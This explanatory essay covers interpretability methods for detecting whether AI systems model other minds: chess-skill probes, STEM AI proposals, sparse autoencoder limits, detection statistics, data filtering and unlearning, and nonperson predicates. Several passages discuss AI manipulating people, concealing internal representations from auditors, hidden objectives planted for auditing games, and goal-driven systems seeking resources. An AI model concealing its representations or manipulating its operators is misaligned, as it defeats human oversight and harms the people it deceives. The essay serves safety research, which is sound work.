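In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small transformers only to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million games between people. The models received no information about who was playing. Since strong and weak players choose different moves, an estimate of the players' skill would help the models predict them.

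Chess players have an Elo rating, on which a player 500 points stronger than another should score about 95% against them. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether the white player was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time in a 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% in the same network with random weights. He then subtracted the average activations for low-skill games from those for high-skill games and used the difference for steering. These are the model's scores against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, with draws counted as half a win:

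| Model and starting position | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The gains are more informative than the losses, because almost any damage could make a model play worse, even if over 98% of its moves remain legal. The improvement after random moves is harder to explain as damage. Karvonen suggests that the model treats the random moves as evidence of weak players and continues the game as such players would. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Adding the vector apparently led the model to use ability that it already had but was not showing. The scores come from complete games, so they also reflect how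 each altered move affected later moves.

It is less clear whose skill the vector represents. If strong players mostly meet other strong players, the vector might represent the quality of the game as a whole. A researcher could test this on games between a strong and a weak player by checking whether changing White's estimated skill alters the predictions for White's moves but not Black's.

Newer chess models receive ratings as an input, so researchers no longer have to find out whether the rating is there. Maia-2, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines, has separate inputs for the ratings of the active player and the opponent. But the study always set them to the same value, so it does not separate the two players either. In Maia-3, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the vector for a rating k lies on a straight line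 between two learned vectors:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

A rating of 1,200 gives a mix of 76% of the weak vector and 24% of the strong one. Researchers can easily change the supposed player while keeping the position fixed, and follow the effect through the network.

### How little of a mind these games require

A player's rating can help predict blunders, but it doesn't show what the player has overlooked or is planning. The partners in Overcooked differ only in two speeds and do their assigned job. Those in the landmark game have a destination, and the agents in the transformer experiments have a handful of hidden states. None of these experiments tests whether a network that was never explicitly trained to model others represents a partner's false belief. The networks are also tiny, so a mechanism easy to isolate in them may be much harder to find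 in a large language model.

The card game Hanabi would be a more demanding test. Players work together and see everyone's cards except their own, so each has to rely on hints from the others. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because the beliefs and intentions of other players matter so much in it. The agents in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) estimate their own cards and simulate what other players would estimate, but only because their designers built in both steps.

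An agent without these built-in steps would be more informative. If its partner is a program that stores a probability for each card the partner might hold, the researcher knows exactly what the partner believes, including when a hint has misled it. The researcher could use a probe to look for that mistaken belief in the agent's activations. They could then edit the activations to represent the correct belief, leave the cards unchanged, and see whether the agent stops giving the hint that would have corrected the mistake.

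## Showing that no model of other minds is present

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes STEM AI, a system that would be trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its safety would depend on using interpretability tools to show that it doesn't model anything outside these problems. Without detailed models of people, the system should be much worse at tricking them. It could still be very useful, for example in working out how proteins fold.

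The behaviorist genie needs a similar check that raises an alarm whenever the system tries to model a human. Arbital allows one possible exception, a somewhat richer model of the programmers' intentions, as long as it is too crude to use for manipulating them. The check would then have to measure how detailed a model is as well as detect whether one exists.

Even a perfect check of one network might not be enough. Hubinger points out that a system that considers only its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside the sandbox. For example, a system looking for a good scheduling algorithm might write a program that predicts when people will be late.

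### Ways to miss a model

Researchers who inspect a STEM system with probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders may find no model of another mind because they looked for the wrong thing. For example, a probe trained to detect where Sally thinks the marble is will not detect what she wants. In a system trained on physics, researchers don't know whose mind the network might model, so they have no labels for training a probe.

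Researchers may also miss a model of other minds because they test the wrong inputs. If the network models a person on one input in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random inputs will include no such input about 90% of the time, because 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90. Researchers need about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Random sampling also doesn't help if the relevant inputs occur only after deployment, such as a message from an operator who is about to switch the system off.

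Sparse autoencoders do not require labels, but they leave part of the activations unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of it, which suggests that the autoencoders had missed some fairly simple structure. In the middle layers, the part that no linear function could predict stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew with the number of active elements held fixed, so larger autoencoders may never explain it. This part seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part, but it still affects the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

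A sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a network's activations and still miss most of the features they represent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. The most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. If a physics system represents people at all, it probably does so rarely, so an autoencoder could easily miss the features researchers are looking for.

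A search of the dictionary could fail because of the choice of layer or the dictionary's design, training data or method of encoding activations, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. A specialised element can also activate in place of a more general one in some cases. For instance, the element for "someone is mistaken" might stay inactive in a story about Sally because an element for "Sally is mistaken" is active instead. An inactive element therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

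The network might also represent the belief in a form that linear methods cannot read. Engels and colleagues cite circular representations in two language models, and layered representations in small recurrent networks, where the layered ones do not lie in any linear subspace. Or the belief might not be represented until a question calls for it. If the lookback account of Llama-3-70B-Instruct is right, a researcher who stopped the network before the question would find the information needed to answer a question about Bob's belief, but not the answer. To certify a system for future use, researchers would have to show that it *cannot* assemble a model of other minds, not only that it hasn't done so yet.

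### Measuring how much a check misses

Researchers can estimate how often a check misses a model of another mind by running it on networks known to contain one. Some of these could be networks trained to estimate other agents' beliefs, like the one that predicts where simulated pedestrians will go. The people running the check should not know which networks contain a model.

Suppose they test 60 such networks and catch all 60. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is

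(1 − m)^60.

A check that misses about 4.9% of networks has a 5% chance of catching all 60 in the test, so a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that limit down to 1%, the researchers would have to catch about 300 networks out of 300. The calculation assumes that the networks are a random sample of those the check is meant for. Sixty copies of one design, trained from different random starting weights, would provide little evidence about other designs.

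What a clean result means also depends on how likely a model of other minds was to begin with. Let p be that probability, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability that the network contains such a model is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With p = 50%, c = 80% and f = 10%, this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. These are the results for other values, still with a false-alarm rate of 10%:

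| Probability before the check | After a clean result, if the catch rate is 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 81% | 51% | 17% |

The top row might describe a small network trained on falling blocks, and the bottom row a chatbot trained on novels and conversations. If a check that detects 95% of models of other minds finds none in the chatbot, the odds that the chatbot has one are still about even.

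A second check helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. If two independent checks with the same error rates both found nothing, the 18% chance that a model of other minds is present would fall to about 5%. But if both checks rely on linear probes and the network represents beliefs nonlinearly, both will miss them, and the second clean result adds almost no evidence.

The false-alarm rate is harder to measure than the catch rate, because measuring it requires networks that certainly do not model minds. Networks with random weights and networks trained on worlds without agents could serve, but both are easy cases. The difficult cases are networks trained on human text, because nobody knows whether they model people.

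Researchers already use known cases to test tools for finding hidden behaviour. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a secret objective or habit, which other people then try to discover. *AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to a varied set of models and describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found the hidden objective. That result is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, and even if they count as independent trials, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

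*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that such results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they transfer to naturally occurring behaviour. A model of other minds that developers add through brief training might be concentrated in a few directions, whereas one that develops over trillions of words could be spread through the whole network. Tests on the first kind would then overstate how often a tool catches the second. A system might also conceal what it represents, and Hubinger thinks it could be very difficult to build tools that withstand this.

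### Traces of people

Even a perfect detector would need a rule for what counts as modelling other minds, because almost anything people make contains information about them. The answers to school physics problems are often round numbers, since teachers choose the values to make the arithmetic easy. A network that learns to expect round numbers has learned something about teachers. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles carry information about the people who designed them, and that it seems hard to specify a transit system for people without modelling people. Arbital gives the example of an AI that reads the instructions for a toaster oven and tries to work out what their writer meant.

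Nearly every useful system would fail a standard of "no information about people." The activations cannot contain more information about the author than the network's input and weights provide, but early layers preserve most of the input. If the wording of a problem shows that its author was writing for children, a good enough probe can usually detect this in the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

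Garrabrant ran into this difficulty in his conversation with Shah. He imagined overseers checking for something like mutual information between the system and human behaviour, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A listener objected that this was too low a bar, and suggested counting only the information that remains once one already knows physics and other background facts:

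I(system; people | background facts).

On this measure, knowing that engineers rarely check the last page of a report would count as knowledge of people, but knowing how much weight a steel beam can carry would not, even though people also know it. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was the wrong measure and thought nobody had yet invented the right concept.

Shah preferred to think of a scale from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no question. The level that matters depends on what the check is for:

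| What a physics system represents | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of authors | Answers tend to be round numbers | Little by itself |
| What people approve of | Reviewers like designs with few parts | Inspection is no longer independent |
| Agents in general | A player with this goal would block that route | A step towards modelling people |
| A particular person's mind | The operator thinks the pump is off | Manipulation |

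Only the last row clearly describes a model of another mind. Garrabrant thought reasoning about agents in general was also worrying, though less so than reasoning about people, and Shah agreed that a strict ban should probably include it. Such a ban would rule out much ordinary work in economics and game theory.

A practical threshold should depend on whether the system uses a model of other minds. Researchers could give the system the same engineering problem several times and vary only what the text implies about the operator, such as whether the operator knows of a fault. If the proposed design changes, something in the text about the operator is affecting it. Researchers could then look for the activations responsible and test whether they represent what the operator believes or only a difference in wording. This would miss a model that the system doesn't use, but it would avoid treating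 every round number as evidence that the system models other minds.

### Filtering, erasing and retraining

Developers could try to prevent a network from learning about minds, most obviously by removing the relevant text from its training data, instead of searching the finished network. Most experiments with this method concern dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered the training data of language models to limit what they learned about biological threats. The filtered models withstood attempts to restore this knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training.

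Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared filtering with other methods, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. They then trained the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens it took until the models predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the data. These are the results for the largest models:

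| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

The unlearning method pushes a trained model's activations on medical text towards a random vector, while trying to keep those on other text unchanged. It added little to filtering, but suppression worked much better. After every 50 ordinary training steps, suppression took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model was originally trained on. *Deep Ignorance* reports a much larger figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge related to biological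 threats instead of measuring when the model could predict text in the field as well as an unfiltered one.

Text about minds would be much harder to filter out than text about medicine. A classifier can find documents about diseases, but statements about what people think and want occur in novels, news reports, court judgments and home repair advice. Suppressing medicine also made the largest model worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. Suppressing theory of mind could do wider damage, because the subjects closest to it include most of what people write about one another.

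A filter might also miss information that no reader would notice. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased other texts, and a second model trained on the paraphrases picked up the preference, even after aggressive filtering of the paraphrases' content. The effect was strong for only two of the five preferences tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines a related effect, in which such preferences pass through lists of numbers, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. A preference for an animal is very different from an ability to track beliefs, so the networks that learned to play Overcooked are a more relevant warning. They suggest that developers may have to remove other agents from the training environment as well as people from the text.

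Developers can also try to erase a concept from the activations. One simple method shifts them so that examples labelled "yes" and "no" have the same average. This can fail on the four kinds of BigToM input. If the activations record only whether the statement is true and whether Noor sees the swap, the two cases in which she believes the statement are at opposite corners of a square, and so are the two in which she doesn't. If the four cases are equally common, both averages are already at the centre of the square, so the method changes nothing. A later layer can still combine the two facts to compute what Noor believes.

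Retraining can test whether a network has really lost an ability. Researchers could count how many false-belief stories the network must be trained on before it can solve new ones, then do the same for a network of the same design that never had the ability. If the first network needs far fewer, it has probably kept some of the machinery. The test should also include kinds of story that weren't used in retraining. If a network is retrained only on stories about moved marbles but soon also solves stories about misleading labels, it has probably recovered an old ability rather than learned a new one.

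Slow relearning is weaker evidence that a network has no model of other minds. The models in which Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine had processed more medical text than the models trained on filtered data alone, yet they took about 20 times as many tokens to catch up. So a network can be slow to learn a subject because its training has made it resistant, even if that training included the subject.

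### Can it be done, and is it worth doing?

Hubinger has argued that interpretability tools cannot, in general, guarantee how a model will behave. He appeals to Rice's theorem from computer science. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent a proof about one particular network. It also depends on programs that can run indefinitely on inputs of any length. A transformer with a fixed maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so undecidability doesn't stop one from testing them all in principle. Doing so is infeasible in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens.

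The theorem also concerns what a program does, whereas a model of another mind is something inside the program. Two networks can give the same answers to every question while only one of them represents beliefs. Hubinger adds that researchers might still be able to check an internal property that guarantees a certain behaviour. For instance, if no path of nonzero weights leads from a component to the output, that component cannot affect any answer, and researchers can establish this without running the network. But they lack a similarly precise description, in terms of weights, of a network that cannot model minds.

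Shah had doubts about the plan as a whole. He granted that AI can do some scientific work without modelling humans, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he thought learning to reason well in general would be much easier with help from humans. He considered STEM AI the less risky approach for systems somewhat more intelligent than people, but the more frightening one for systems far more intelligent. A system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources. This would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it might learn about them very quickly. If so, a finding that the system has no model of other minds would be valid only for a limited time.

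Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever. He also thought the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, so both were worth investigating. Shah still thought training with human feedback was over a hundred times more likely to work, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

The sceptical commenter on Arbital's page is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He thought the behaviorist genie was not worth thinking about until people had run out of urgent problems. In his view, building one would require extraordinary coordination, either within a group that had taken over the world or across the whole world, and would happen only if all reasonable ways of controlling AI had failed. Hubinger sees a drawback specific to STEM AI. Because it cannot think about people, it cannot help align other AI systems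 with what people want, but the technology it produces could make those systems easier to build.

These are good reasons not to rely entirely on a negative result, but weaker reasons not to run the check. With the rates used above, a negative result lowers the probability that a model of other minds is present from 50% to 18%, while a positive result raises it to 89%. Developers who have tried to keep information about people out of a system's training data would learn something important from a positive result, even though a negative one would not have proved the system safe.

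### When a model of a mind might be a mind

Whether mindcrime occurs depends on whether a representation of a mind is itself a mind, and finding the representation does not show this. According to Arbital, a simulation of Anna could matter morally without being an exact copy of her or even having experiences like hers.

To avoid creating such a person by accident, *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a test with two possible results, "Definitely not a person" and "Don't know". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. It must also clear enough programs for developers to build a capable AI, so a test that cleared only rocks would be useless. Developers could build such a test without a full theory of consciousness, by identifying some condition that every person meets and clearing only programs that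 do not meet it.

Such a condition is hard to find. Arbital points out that one cannot safely clear even all simulations of gravity, because a large enough system of moving bodies could in principle work as a computer that runs a person. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward proposes agency, theory of mind and self-awareness as necessary conditions for an AI to be a person, and finds the evidence about current systems inconclusive. If theory of mind is necessary, a computation without it could be cleared. But the condition applies to the simulated Anna, not to the system that simulates her. A probe that finds the system's model of Anna's beliefs does not show whether that model can itself represent other people's beliefs.

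A system that models no other minds could still contain a person. Arbital discusses the possibility that the most efficient program for some internal task, such as allocating memory, happens to be conscious. Even a perfect check for models of other minds could miss such a program, because it might represent nobody but itself. Developers could not safely find out by running the program and asking it, because running it might create the person they were trying to avoid creating.
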